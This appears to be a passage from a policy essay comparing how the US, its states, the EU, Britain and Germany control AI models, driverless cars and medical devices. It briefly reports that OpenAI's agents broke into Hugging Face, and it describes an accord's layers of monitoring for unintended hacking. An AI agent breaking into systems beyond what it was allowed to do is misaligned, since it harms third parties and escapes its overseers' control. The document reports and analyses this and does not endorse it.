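OpenAI had planned to release GPT-5.6 to everyone in late June, but at the government's request it launched a limited preview on 26 June instead. It had thought it might need to stagger the release, but Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026) reports that it hadn't expected a limit of around 20 partners, with the government approving each customer. In its launch announcement, OpenAI said such a process shouldn't become "the long-term default", because it keeps the best tools from people who need them, including those who defend computer systems.

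On 8 July the administration approved a broad launch. OpenAI had therefore waited 12 days for permission that no law required.

Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) cites a source who said OpenAI had been working with officials on the release since before the Anthropic letter. That explains why officials had seen the model early. It explains less convincingly why OpenAI accepted a list of approved customers, which its chief executive, Sam Altman, publicly called bad news. OpenAI may have accepted the list because of what had happened to Anthropic.

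### A secret framework and a public accord

Officials finished the voluntary framework in early August and refused to publish it. A columnist at Semafor argued there was little to hide yet, because the methods for testing models were still primitive. Fortune (2026) quotes Adam Thierer of R Street, a free-market think tank, who expected something "far more arbitrary and burdensome" than Biden's rules. Lori Trahan, a Democratic congresswoman, wanted to move the work from the national security agencies to a civilian agency.

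On 29 September Trump and six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Elon Musk's xAI, which is part of SpaceX) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. "Super intelligence" is the administration's new term for AI. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes four layers of control. A company monitors its models for dangerous abilities and unintended hacking, an internal team checks that this monitoring works, an outside auditor checks it again, and an independent board committee receives all the reports. The accord created no legal requirements, but Trump told reporters that it was morally binding and that AI companies should police themselves.

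The accord had no dates until 3 December, when the White House announced some after a meeting with the six companies. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*, lists them:

| Deadline | What each company has agreed to do |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form an internal safety team, hire an outside auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls |
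| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls, and aim to hold a board committee meeting to review compliance |

Stan points out that no deadline applies to the auditors' actual work. Unlike a notified body in the EU, an auditor under the accord can't hold up a sale. A company whose auditor finds serious faults has promised only to fix them and could release its model in the meantime.

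### The argument over the word "licensing"

Adam Conner of the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, has made the fullest case that this is licensing in practice. In *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, he grants that no single step creates a licensing regime, but argues that together they do. The government sets a standard, decides who gets early access and tells companies when they may release. The framework is voluntary, but the companies have seen what happened to Anthropic. In his 2026 Lawfare article, *The Many Open Questions*, Conner adds that without the text, nobody outside knows which models the framework covers or who may read it.

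Some on the right agree. One writer called the order an involuntary approval regime when Trump signed it, and later wrote in the Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) that June's events had proved this correct.

The opposing case is mainly legal. Just Security points out that the June order rests on no statute that would allow compulsory permits, and predicts that courts would quickly block any attempt to require them. There is also no application form, no published test and no penalty for releasing a covered model without showing it to anyone. Anthropic had already released Fable when the letter came, so the government's action was closer to a product recall. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* still calls it licensing, but an arbitrary kind that begins after release.

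The legal objection is right about the order but doesn't help a company much, because a judge has very little to strike down when a cabinet secretary, instead of issuing a rule, asks a chief executive to wait. The lawsuit over the Anthropic letter also lost most of its purpose once Lutnick withdrew the controls.

Whether a request amounts to a licence depends on what a company expects to happen if it refuses. Suppose a new model would bring in $20 million a day. A 12-day wait like OpenAI's would cost $240 million, and a 19-day ban like Anthropic's $380 million. A developer weighing only those sales would accept the wait if it thought refusing had more than about a 63 percent chance of leading to such a ban (240 divided by 380). In practice a much smaller chance would probably be enough, because a ban also sends customers to competitors and nobody knows at the start how long it will last.

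"Licensing in practice" therefore seems a fair description of what happened to GPT-5.6, but the case that the United States now has a licensing system is weaker. Conner's evidence covers three models from two companies over less than four weeks. The best test would be a company publicly refusing a request, and none has yet done so.

### What the states require

California's SB 53, a state law in force since January 2026, applies to developers of models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, ten times the EU's threshold for its strictest rules on models. Most of the duties fall on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. They must publish a framework explaining how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks, defined as risks that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion of damage in a single incident. When they release a new model, they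 must also publish a report summarizing their risk assessments and the extent to which outsiders took part in them.

Nobody approves either document. But a company must follow its framework once it is published, and California's attorney general can seek a penalty of up to $1 million for each violation. Companies must also report serious safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger.

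New York's RAISE Act will impose similar duties from 1 January 2027. Developers will have 72 hours to report an incident, and a new office in the state's financial regulator will supervise them. The version legislators passed in June 2025 was stricter and would have banned the release of a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated amendments that brought it close to SB 53.

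Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed California's SB 1047 in September 2024. The bill would have covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations at a cost of over $100 million. Before training, a developer would have needed a written safety protocol and a way to shut the model down completely. Before release, it would have had to assess whether the model could cause or enable critical harm, such as mass casualties, and could not have released a model that posed an unreasonable risk of doing so. An outside auditor would have checked compliance every year. Newsom argued that focusing on the largest models could give the public a false sense of security, since smaller ones might be just as dangerous.

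A year later he signed SB 53, which also focuses on the largest models and came from the same state senator, Scott Wiener. SB 53 dropped the earlier bill's ban on dangerous releases, its compulsory audit and its large fines. For a first violation that caused serious harm, SB 1047 would have allowed a penalty of up to 10 percent of the cost of the computing power used in training. For a model that took $1 billion of computing to train, the maximum would have been $100 million, a hundred times the maximum under SB 53.

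Colorado's 2024 AI law concerned discrimination by software of any size that played a substantial part in decisions about jobs, loans, housing and similar matters, so it would have covered the tool that rejected Ana. The tool's developer would have had to give employers documents about its training data and known risks, and take reasonable care to prevent discrimination. Employers would have had to assess the tool's effects. The maximum penalty was $20,000 per violation, and because Colorado counts each affected consumer separately, violations affecting 500 applicants could have cost the developer $10 million.

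That law never took effect. Colorado's legislators postponed it, then replaced it in May 2026 with a narrower one that starts on 1 January 2027. The new law drops the duty of care and the assessments. Developers must still give documentation to the companies that use their tools, and those companies must tell people like Ana about the software and explain a decision that goes against them. Ana can't sue under either law, because only the attorney general can enforce them.

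| | SB 53 | RAISE Act | Colorado, 2024 version | SB 1047 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage | Over 10^26 operations, with most duties only above $500 million in revenue | Much the same | Software that influences important decisions about people | Over 10^26 operations and $100 million in training costs |
| Main duty before release | Publish a safety framework and a report on the model | Much the same | Document the system for customers | Test the model, and don't release it if the risk is unreasonable |
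| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | $20,000 per violation | 10 percent of computing cost, then 30 percent |
| Status | In force | Starts January 2027 | Replaced before it took effect | Vetoed |

### Washington against the states

The Trump administration has tried to get rid of some of these laws while extending its own control over models. Trump's order of December 2025 aimed to discourage state rules that conflict with his preference for light regulation. Besides providing for the task force to challenge state laws in court, it told White House advisers to work with Congress on a "uniform" federal framework that would override state AI laws. The final text limits what that legislation should override. Morrison Foerster (2025) notes that an earlier draft, which Republicans in Congress had opposed, lacked these limits. Davis Wright Tremaine (2025)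 expected states to challenge any concrete steps the administration took.

The administration's clearest target has been Colorado. The Justice Department joined xAI's lawsuit against the state's discrimination law, according to the law firm Pillsbury. Legislators replaced the law soon afterwards, but the lawsuit may not have been decisive, because they had already been uneasy enough to postpone the law.

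Congress has several proposals but has passed no statute. In early June, Republican Jay Obernolte and Trahan circulated a draft that would have created federal rules and temporarily overridden some state rules. They introduced the resulting bill, the FRONTIER Act, on 23 July. It would give the Commerce Department oversight of advanced models. MINT Lab (2026) notes that Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran filed a competing bill the same day, so the House had two different plans for who should hold emergency powers over the same few companies.

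OpenAI made its own proposal in June, called "reverse federalism". According to the Institute for Security and Technology, the proposal would write SB 53, the RAISE Act and a similar Illinois bill into federal law. If Congress did this, the largest developers would have a single set of duties, much the same as before. If Congress overrode the state laws without replacing them, California's score for advanced models would fall from 2 to 0.

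### From 0 to 4

| Measure | Score | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14409 and its framework | 0 in law | Participation is voluntary |
| Commerce Department letter, 12 to 30 June | 4 | Anthropic needed a government licence for foreign users of two models it had already released |
| Limited launch of GPT-5.6 | 0 in law, 4 in effect | OpenAI waited for approval that no law required |
| White House Accord | 0 in law | If binding, it would be close to a 3 |
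| SB 53 | 2 | Developers publish documents, and nobody approves them |
| RAISE Act, from January 2027 | 2 | As SB 53 |
| Colorado, 2024 version | 2, never in force | Developers had to document their systems |
| Colorado, 2026 version, from January 2027 | 2 | As before, with fewer duties |
| SB 1047 | 3, vetoed | Developers would have judged the safety of their own models |

The scale covers the law as written, so GPT-5.6 needs two scores. Someone who read only American statutes in July 2026 would have found no federal requirements for OpenAI.

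The EU's law on advanced models is stricter than California's, with a score of 3 against 2. For a few weeks, though, the American government was in effect stricter than either.

### Permission by letter

The American and European approaches differ most in predictability. A developer can work out from the EU AI Act whether a model will pass 10^25 operations and what obligations follow. The American threshold is a classified test, and a developer has to ask for the result. In June, Axios' *AI+ Government* called the American approach a "shadow AI policy" of case-by-case interventions without clear rules. Mayer Brown suggests that the Commerce Department could remedy this without a new law by publishing a list of the technical features that bring a model under export control.

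European rules are also vague in places, such as on how much risk counts as "systemic", but a company that disagrees with the Commission can argue over what a published text means.

Appeals differ for the same reason. A developer can tell the Commission that its model poses no systemic risk despite its size, and can challenge the Commission's decisions before the EU's courts. The June order creates no rights that anyone can enforce against the government (section 5(c)). Export controls have a legal basis, but Congress exempted most decisions under the 2018 statute from the usual law on challenging federal agencies, so a company must show that officials exceeded their powers or violated the Constitution. Anthropic also had little information on which to base a challenge. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* noted that the government hadn't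 published the letter, and Anthropic said it had received the evidence only orally.

Secrecy also makes favouritism hard to detect. Conner gives the example of an administration that names the Republican National Committee a trusted partner before an election but not the Democratic National Committee. He offers no evidence that this has happened, but under the current arrangement outsiders could not find out if it had.

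The two systems also cover different companies. The EU's rules bind every developer that offers a large enough model in Europe, including American and Chinese ones. The American approach depends on contact with officials and on control over exports, so it mainly affects companies based in the United States. After the July break-in, for instance, the safeguards on American commercial models blocked Hugging Face's investigators, who turned to a Chinese model they could run on their own computers. Microsoft also develops advanced models, according to the Center for American Progress, but it is not one of the six companies that signed the accord.

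Informal control has the advantage of speed. The Commerce Department stopped the use of Fable within hours of sending its letter, at a time when the EU's AI Office had no enforcement powers. If the danger had been as great as officials apparently believed, a slower procedure could have failed. Anthropic itself thinks the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but wants it done through a "transparent, fair, clear" process set out in a statute.

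### The exception for disorder

The American government tells companies when they may sell their products, which fits poorly with the claim that common-law countries leave AI to the courts. La Porta and colleagues can account for this, because they expect every country to turn to direct state control when it faces severe disorder. Trump's officials did describe the matter as a security issue. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that the June order treats AI both as a strategic asset and as a new means of attack.

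With an exception for severe disorder, the theory could explain almost anything the US government does. Leaving AI companies alone would be normal for a common-law government, and licensing them would be a response to an emergency. Neither outcome would contradict the theory unless we can define severe disorder without looking at how the government reacted.

The events of 2026 allow a rough test of whether disorder leads to control. If it does, the strictest measures should follow the worst incidents. In June officials banned two models over a technique whose only publicly described results were minor. In July OpenAI's agents broke into another company, and the main public response from the White House was a non-binding accord. The stricter measure therefore followed the less serious incident, though officials may have tightened the secret framework after July, which would weaken this evidence.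 Transformer suggests the ban may have had a simpler motive, the administration's long feud with Anthropic over the military's use of its models. If that is right, neither disorder nor legal family explains much about the ban.

Comparing countries also tests the exception, which implies that common-law governments will act more like civil-law ones in an emergency, but not that they will intervene more than civil-law governments do. Fable was a possible danger to Europeans too, yet no European government is known to have ordered its withdrawal. The comparison is unfair in one respect, because Anthropic is an American company and Washington could stop it with a letter.

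Shavell's explanation, that control depends on the type of risk, fits American policy better than legal family does. In the first half of 2026 the same administration joined a lawsuit against rules on discriminatory software and banned a model that it thought could help hackers. But Shavell's reasoning applies equally to models that could help someone make a biological weapon, and the June order's test leaves those out.

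The state laws fit the economists' theory better than the federal measures do. SB 53 resembles the disclosure rules for selling shares, which La Porta and colleagues found to be stricter in common-law countries. California's governor signed this disclosure law after vetoing a bill that would have banned some AI releases.

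## Driverless cars and medical devices

American officials improvised most of their controls on AI models within a few months, so those controls may be weak evidence of the country's lasting habits. Cars and medical devices have had settled rules for decades. Both now often contain AI, and companies sell much the same products in common-law and civil-law countries. If legal family determines how strictly governments control AI, the two groups of countries should differ in how strictly they regulate these products.

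### Who certifies an ordinary car

Under a 1966 US statute, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration sets safety standards for features such as brakes and seat belts, and manufacturers certify that each car meets them. The agency doesn't approve models before sale. It buys some cars from dealers and tests them, and it can order a recall if they fail or have a dangerous defect. On the scale for ex ante control, this would be a 3.

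A carmaker in the EU needs type approval, which would rate a 4. It submits sample vehicles for testing, and a national authority certifies the design before the first sale. The maker then declares that every later car matches the approved type.

The hypothesis holds so far, but it fails for other countries. Britain and Australia are common-law countries, but they require type approval. South Korea, whose commercial law is of German origin, switched to American-style self-certification in 2003. The United States is also inconsistent, because manufacturers can't sell a new model there until the Environmental Protection Agency has certified its emissions. Its rules for the same car therefore score 3 for crash safety and 4 for emissions.

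Type approval doesn't always work better. European authorities and the American agency had certified Volkswagen's diesel cars, whose software reduced emissions only during official tests. University researchers found the discrepancy in 2014 by measuring exhaust on the road.

### Fifty thousand miles, twice

Driverless cars in the United States must meet the federal standards for ordinary cars, but the states decide whether they may drive themselves. California has the strictest rules. It updated them in April 2026, and California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) sets out the stages. The DMV is the state's Department of Motor Vehicles. A company that wants to run driverless taxis has to do the following:

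1. Get a testing permit and drive 50,000 miles with a safety driver in the car.
2. Get a second permit and drive another 50,000 miles with nobody at the wheel.
3. Apply for a deployment permit, with test data and a "safety case", a structured argument that the hardware, software and operations are safe.
4. Get a separate permit from the California Public Utilities Commission to charge passengers.

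California DMV's *Article 3.8. Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles* sets out the details of the third step. The application costs $3,275. The company must report its collisions, sudden braking and stranded vehicles from the past year, and prove that it could pay damages after a crash. The company itself certifies some things, including compliance with the federal standards. But the DMV approves the application only if the testing convinces it that the system poses no "unreasonable risk" of death or injury, and it may consult outside experts. The permit covers particular places, road types, speeds and hours, and the company must apply again before expanding to a new area or adding a new model.

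The test miles alone can't show that a car is safe. Americans drive roughly 80 million miles for every road death, 800 times the total of 100,000 test miles that California requires. A car could easily complete those test miles without killing anyone and still be much more dangerous than a human driver. The DMV therefore depends heavily on the safety case, which the company writes.

Arizona is also a common-law state, but a company can run driverless taxis there after submitting its own written statement that they meet the state's conditions. Arizona would therefore score a 3, compared with California's 4.

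### Waymo leaves the freeways

Waymo, a sister company of Google, runs driverless taxis in California. In November 2026, three of its cars entered a construction closure on a freeway south of San Francisco, and another seemed to try to pass a highway patrol car that was holding back traffic. On 11 November the state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) barred the company from all California freeways. A DMV spokesman quoted in KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’* (2026) called its freeway driving "an imminent hazard to public safety". The order restricted Waymo's testing permit as well as its deployment permit, according to *DMV Grounds Waymo Robotaxis on California Freeways, Including LA* (2026), so the company can't test driverless cars on those roads either.

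Waymo's cars had already driven into construction zones in May, and the DMV had imposed earlier restrictions. In June, Waymo recalled nearly 4,000 cars to fix the problem, TechCrunch reported. Such a recall is usually a software update, and the manufacturer decides what the update contains. The recall didn't prevent the November incidents, but the permit let the DMV take the cars off the freeways at once.

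The procedure also favours the DMV. Waymo can request a hearing, which the department must hold within 21 days, but this doesn't suspend the order. The restriction lasts until Waymo convinces officials that it has fixed the problem. A lawsuit could hardly have had the same effect. According to Fortune, Waymo said that nobody was hurt, so there was no injured person to bring one.

The order applies only to California, but Waymo stopped using freeways everywhere. *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* (Aguilar Prieto, 2026) notes that the company had been driving on them in five of its 13 operating areas, including Phoenix, where Arizona had never required approval. Waymo may have thought it unwise to keep driving on freeways in Phoenix when California had just called this a hazard. A strict state can therefore affect companies' behaviour in lenient ones, at least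 when the same software drives all the cars.

The DMV used this power in October 2023, when it suspended Cruise's driverless permits after one of the company's cars dragged a pedestrian about 20 feet. General Motors, Cruise's parent company, stopped funding the taxi business the following year.

### Britain's authorisations and permits

Britain also requires official permission, under the UK Parliament's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* (2024). Before ministers can authorise any vehicle, Parliament has to approve a statement of safety principles. The principles must aim for driverless cars at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers".

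The transport secretary then decides whether a vehicle can drive itself safely and legally, and specifies where and in what circumstances it may do so. A reputable, financially sound company must take responsibility for keeping the vehicle up to that standard. If nobody in the vehicle will be in charge, the Act also allows ministers to require a licensed operator, who must detect and deal with problems during the journey.

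The transport secretary can suspend an authorisation after a single traffic offence involving the car being at fault, and can suspend it temporarily on suspicion alone while officials investigate. Under California's rules, the DMV can act immediately only if there is an "imminent hazard" or another listed reason.

Taxi services have their own permits, which companies have been able to apply for since 15 May 2026. *Automated passenger services permitting in London* (Connick, 2026) explains that a national agency grants them but needs the consent of local authorities, which in London include Transport for London. But Britain requires no special permit for tests with a human ready to take over, as long as the vehicle is roadworthy and insured and the company obeys ordinary traffic law.

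In August 2026, Transport for London approved a service by Uber and the British company Wayve. Every car must have a licensed driver on board, so the service isn't yet driverless (newmobility.news, *London clears Wayve and Uber for supervised robotaxi rides*, 2026). It is limited to 15 vehicles and one year (London Assembly, *Transport Committee responds to TfL approval of supervised robocab service in London*, 2026). The government plans to have the full scheme for authorising vehicles running in the second half of 2027.

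### Germany's three approvals

Germany passed a law on driverless vehicles in 2021, three years before Britain. It covers "Level 4" systems, which can drive without human help but only in certain conditions. The Federal Ministry for Digital and Transport's *German Framework for Autonomous Driving* (2024) describes three stages:

1. The Federal Motor Transport Authority approves the vehicle.
2. A state authority approves the area where it will operate, or the federal motorway company does so for motorways.
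3. The owner registers the vehicle, showing both approvals and proof of insurance.

The German law lists what the vehicle must be able to do, such as stopping safely if it could continue only by breaking traffic law. If it can't avoid injuring someone, it must not choose between people by age, sex or other personal characteristics, according to the Library of Congress' *Germany* (2021). A human "technical supervisor" must be able to switch it off remotely, but doesn't have to watch it constantly.

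Hardly anyone has used the full procedure. *Autonomes Fahren* (Wissenschaftliche Dienste des Deutschen Bundestages, 2026), a report by the German parliament's research service, found that no vehicle had a Level 4 operating permit in late April 2026. A research shuttle in Braunschweig received "road approval" in December 2025, according to TU Braunschweig's *Level 4 RAION shuttle receives road approval* (2025), but this may have been a permit for trials. Trial permits are much more common. The Federal Motor Transport Authority had approved 91 automated systems for testing by June 2024, about ten of them at Level 4.

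The studies and companies that the parliamentary researchers reviewed mostly attributed the absence of driverless vehicles on the roads to the lack of common international rules, rather than to the three approvals. Without common rules, it is hard to sell enough vehicles outside Germany. The EU offers type approval for Level 4 vehicles, but only for small series of up to 1,500 a year. Low demand is also a problem. Mercedes-Benz and BMW already had approval for a less advanced system that lets the driver look away from the road, but both dropped it in early 2026 because it was expensive and few customers wanted it.

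California, Britain and Germany all score 4 for driverless taxis. Two of the three have common law.

### After a crash

Someone hit by a driverless car in Germany wouldn't need to prove that its software was defective. The car's registered keeper is strictly liable for injuries it causes, and the injured person could claim directly from the keeper's insurer. The German parliament doubled the maximum liability for personal injury to €10 million for automated vehicles. The parliamentary researchers think the harder dispute comes afterwards, when the insurer tries to recover the money from the manufacturer and has to prove what went wrong.

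Britain has a similar rule in a 2018 statute. The insurer of an automated vehicle generally pays the victim first and can then pursue whoever was responsible. According to Simmons & Simmons' *Liability to Licensing* (2026), this statute is already in force, but ministers are still writing many of the detailed rules under the 2024 Act. Britain therefore had special liability rules for driverless cars before it had a system for licensing them.

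In Los Angeles, Marta would normally have to prove negligence or a defect. Before California gives a company a permit, it requires insurance, a bond or proof of the company's own funds, usually for $5 million, to make sure the company can pay damages. This addresses Shavell's concern about companies that can't cover the harm they cause, at least for ordinary accidents.

Britain's liability rules for driverless cars are closer to Germany's than to California's, even though Britain and California both have common law. None of the three combines strict control with weak liability, or weak control with strong liability.

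### A stroke detector in two markets

In the United States, a company that makes software to look for signs of a stroke in brain scans and alert a specialist needs permission from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). The FDA regulates software as a medical device if the maker intends it to diagnose or treat disease. A general chatbot that answers a question about a headache usually falls outside this definition.

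The FDA has three main routes to market. It exempts many low-risk devices, such as bandages, from all of them.

| Route | Suitable devices | What the company must show | Typical time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 510(k) clearance | Similar to a device already on sale | The new device is "substantially equivalent" to the old one | Four to five months |
| De Novo | Low or moderate risk, with no similar device on sale | Safety and effectiveness, given suitable controls | About a year |
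| Premarket approval | Highest risk, such as many implants | Safety and effectiveness, usually from clinical trials | About a year, after the trials |

In 2018 the FDA authorised Viz.ai's stroke detector through the De Novo route. Later companies could use the faster 510(k) route by comparing their products with it. The agency can also approve a plan for future updates that lets a developer retrain its model within agreed limits without applying again each time.

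In the EU, the company would need a certificate from a notified body. Makers of the lowest-risk devices certify themselves, but a 2017 regulation puts nearly all diagnostic software in a higher class. The notified body audits the company's quality management and examines technical and clinical evidence for the software. The certificate lasts up to five years. In surveys by the European Commission, notified bodies most often said the process took 13 to 18 months. (The AI Act's own requirements for such devices will start in August 2028.)

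By July 2025 the FDA's public list contained almost 1,250 devices with AI, about three-quarters of them for radiology. About 97 percent had come through the 510(k) route, so only a few dozen had come through the other two routes. The list isn't complete, and it has grown since.

The EU has no comparable official count, and companies did not have to use the main parts of its device database until May 2026. The best comparison is an older one by Urs Muehlematter and colleagues, who found 222 AI devices authorised in the United States and 240 in Europe between 2015 and early 2020. Of the 124 found in both places, 80 had reached the European market first.

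Europe was then generally regarded as the easier market. Since its stricter regulation took effect in 2021, many companies have applied in the United States first. The two systems switched places within a few years, although no country changed its legal family.

### Where the FDA is stricter

Both systems score 4, but the American one is closer to a licence in the strict sense. FDA employees decide whether the stroke detector may go on sale. In Europe, a notified body decides, and the manufacturer chooses and pays that body. The FDA also charges fees, but a company that dislikes its decision can't apply to a different American regulator instead.

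The FDA also examines more devices individually. Each non-exempt device needs its own application, whereas a European notified body can examine a representative sample of a company's medium-risk products. For the riskiest devices, American law has required evidence of effectiveness since 1976. Europe's older rules mainly required that a device be safe and perform as the manufacturer claimed, so a device that measured something accurately could pass even if the measurement didn't help patients. The 2017 regulation has narrowed this gap.

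In other respects Europe is stricter. It requires clinical evidence for every device, though not always a new trial, while the FDA clears many devices without clinical evidence. The 510(k) route can also perpetuate mistakes. In the 1990s the FDA cleared a surgical mesh for treating incontinence, and other companies got their own meshes cleared by comparing them with it. The original manufacturer recalled its mesh in 1999, but the later products stayed on sale. More than 100,000 American women eventually sued the makers of pelvic mesh.

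They could do so because 510(k) clearance doesn't prevent lawsuits, as the US Supreme Court decided in 1996. But in *Riegel v. Medtronic*, a 2008 case about a catheter that burst in a patient's artery, the court held that full premarket approval blocks most state-law claims over a device's design. Congress had written this protection into the 1976 statute.

This is close to what Schwartzstein and Shleifer recommend, because the products that officials have examined most thoroughly get the strongest protection. It is also the reverse of what the two-part hypothesis would suggest, since a common-law country requires government approval for its riskiest devices and then limits what patients can recover. In Europe, a certificate gives the manufacturer no such protection.

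### Poison, contraceptives and breast implants

The FDA got its power to stop sales after a poisoning in 1937. A Tennessee company, S. E. Massengill, sold a liquid form of sulfanilamide, a drug against infections. Its chemist had dissolved the drug in diethylene glycol, a poison used in antifreeze, and the company had checked the mixture's flavour but not whether it was toxic. More than 100 people died, many of them children. No federal law required a safety test, and officials could seize the medicine only because the label called it an "elixir", which wrongly implied that it contained alcohol. In 1938 Congress required companies to show the FDA that new drugs were safe before selling them.

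That law didn't require approval of medical devices. In the early 1970s A. H. Robins sold the Dalkon Shield, a contraceptive device placed in the womb, to more than two million American women. Its string could draw bacteria into the womb, and it caused serious infections and at least 15 deaths. The women it harmed relied on liability. Their lawsuits continued for years, Robins went bankrupt in 1985, and a court-supervised fund of almost $2.5 billion then paid the victims. Congress extended approval before sale to devices in 1976, which gave later patients a licensing system as well as liability.

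Europe's disaster involved a device that had already passed an outside check. The French company Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP) secretly filled breast implants with cheap industrial silicone for much of the 2000s. A German notified body, TÜV Rheinland, had certified PIP's quality management, but it announced its visits in advance and PIP hid the evidence. French officials discovered the fraud in 2010, when about 300,000 women worldwide had the implants. The FDA had inspected PIP's factory in 2000 for a different product, saline implants, and had sent the company a warning letter about its manufacturing.

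PIP went bankrupt, so many victims sued TÜV Rheinland for negligence, and French courts ordered it to compensate some of them. The EU responded with the 2017 regulation, which requires unannounced inspections and stricter supervision of notified bodies but didn't create a European equivalent of the FDA.

After each disaster, legislators filled the particular gap in the rules that it had exposed. This explains why American law treated drugs and devices differently for nearly 40 years, which the country's common-law tradition can't explain.

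### Thalidomide and the German exception

Thalidomide allows a more direct comparison of the two explanations. The German company Grünenthal began selling it as a sedative in 1957, and doctors later found that it caused severe birth defects. Germany had no system for approving medicines before sale. In the United States, the 1938 law required the manufacturer to apply to the FDA, where the reviewer Frances Kelsey kept asking for better evidence until the danger became known. The drug harmed thousands of babies in Germany, compared with 17 recorded cases in the United States, where doctors had handed out trial samples.

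Civil-law countries were among both the earliest and the latest to license medicines. Norway and Sweden had approval systems before the United States, a common-law country, and France had required a permit since 1941. Germany introduced full approval with a 1976 statute, four decades after the American law. The same statute made drug companies strictly liable for injuries, so Germany tightened control before sale and liability after harm together.

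Disasters are also only a partial explanation. Reformers had been trying to replace America's old drug law since 1933, and a government committee had recommended controls on devices in 1970. The deaths seem to have ended a political deadlock rather than given legislators a new idea. We also remember disasters better when they led to laws. In 2018 an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona. The governor suspended Uber's tests, but the state still relies on companies' own statements. California, by contrast, passed its permit law in 2012, before a driverless car had killed anyone.

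The form of control depends more on the regulatory institutions a country already has. The FDA had licensed drugs for decades when Congress gave it authority over medical devices, and Europe already had notified bodies when the PIP breast implant fraud was exposed. This partly supports La Porta and colleagues, who expect lawmakers to reuse familiar tools. But the tools differ by product within each country and don't consistently match the country's legal family.

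| Product | United States | Britain | EU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary car, crash safety | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| Ordinary car, emissions | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Driverless taxi | 4 in California, 3 in Arizona | 4 | 4 in Germany |
| Software that detects strokes | 4, from a public agency | 4, usually from a private body | 4, usually from a private body |

The idea that dangerous products get stricter control fits the last two rows fairly well, but it doesn't explain why the United States lets carmakers certify their own crash safety when about 40,000 people a year die on its roads. La Porta and colleagues' exception for emergencies doesn't explain the American licences either, because the 1938 drug law has outlasted the emergency that produced it by almost 90 years.

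## Ten other countries compared

Europe and the United States make only two cases, and a pattern across legal families needs more than that. The ten countries here are Britain, India, Singapore, Australia and Canada, which La Porta and colleagues code as common law, and Japan, South Korea, China, Brazil and Vietnam, which have civil law. (Earlier papers put China and Vietnam in a separate socialist group.)

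Each country is scored from 0 to 4 on the strictest AI-specific requirement in its national law that ordinary commercial software must meet before release. The scores reflect the law in early December 2026. They exclude cars and medical devices, which most governments control anyway, and narrow criminal offences such as making sexual deepfakes.

### Britain and its judges

Britain scores 0 because a developer there can release a chatbot or a hiring tool without testing, registering or declaring anything. The government's AI Security Institute has more than 100 technical specialists, according to *Artificial Intelligence Policy*, a ministerial statement to Parliament (Narayan, 2026). It examines advanced models, but can test only what companies agree to show it. In *Guardrails for growth* (2026), MPs on the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee listed ten gaps in British law, including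 the lack of any legal power to obtain a model before release or to stop a company from deploying it.

The government doesn't want to fill those two gaps by statute. Jonathan Reynolds, the business secretary, told the BBC on 6 December that Britain might lose access to the most advanced models if it passed a new law (Constantin, 2026, *Reynolds says UK AI law is 'not something any one country could pass'*). He also opposed making independent testing before release a legal duty. Officials feared that a new regulator could end the Institute's early access to American tools. These objections reflect worries about bargaining power rather than a preference for courts. Most of the leading developers are American or Chinese, and they could give up British customers more easily than European ones. Liam Byrne, who chairs the committee, thinks Parliament can still set terms for AI sold in Britain.

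British confidence in the courts is clearer on who pays for harm. On 7 July 2026 the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce published *Liability for AI harms under the private law of England and Wales*, a legal statement by six lawyers, Lavy, Munden and colleagues. It concludes that existing English law can deal with harm from AI and that the country needs no special regime. The Ministry of Justice supports the taskforce and a senior judge, Sir Geoffrey Vos, chairs it, according to Fountain Court's *Jacob Turner co authors UK Jurisdiction Taskforce Legal Statement on AI Harms* (2026). The statement doesn't bind any court, but Mills & Reeve expects it to be influential (*FutureProof*, 2026).

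Enyo Law's *Liability in the Age of AI* (2026) explains the reasoning in detail. Lavy and colleagues start with contracts, because most companies in an AI supply chain have a contract with the next company in the chain. Clyde & Co's *The UK Jurisdictional Taskforce Legal Statement and European developments* (2026) gives the example of a retailer whose AI system badly underestimates demand before Christmas. Under the taskforce's approach, whether the retailer recovers its lost sales would depend mostly on what its supplier promised and what the contract excluded.

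People without a contract, such as a patient whose doctor relied on a faulty AI diagnosis, generally have to prove negligence. The most likely defendants are a careless user and the maker of a narrow application. The developer of the underlying general-purpose model is less likely to be liable for a use it couldn't foresee. Developers aren't normally liable when criminals misuse a model, unless the model was obviously dangerous or they could and should have stopped the misuse. They are liable for what a model does autonomously, unless nobody could have foreseen acts of that kind. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in the same month, so a developer would now find it hard to argue that a break-in by an agent was unforeseeable.

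Professionals can also be negligent for *not* using AI. Lavy and colleagues give the example of an auditor who misses fraud among similar transactions too numerous for any human to review one by one.

English law imposes strict liability for AI only when the AI is part of a physical product. Marta could therefore sue over a lift in London without proving fault, and so could the owner of a dangerous smart fridge, but someone injured by a chatbot's advice probably couldn't. A judge will always have a rule to apply to AI harm, but if nobody was at fault and nobody had promised anything, the loss generally stays with the person who suffered it.

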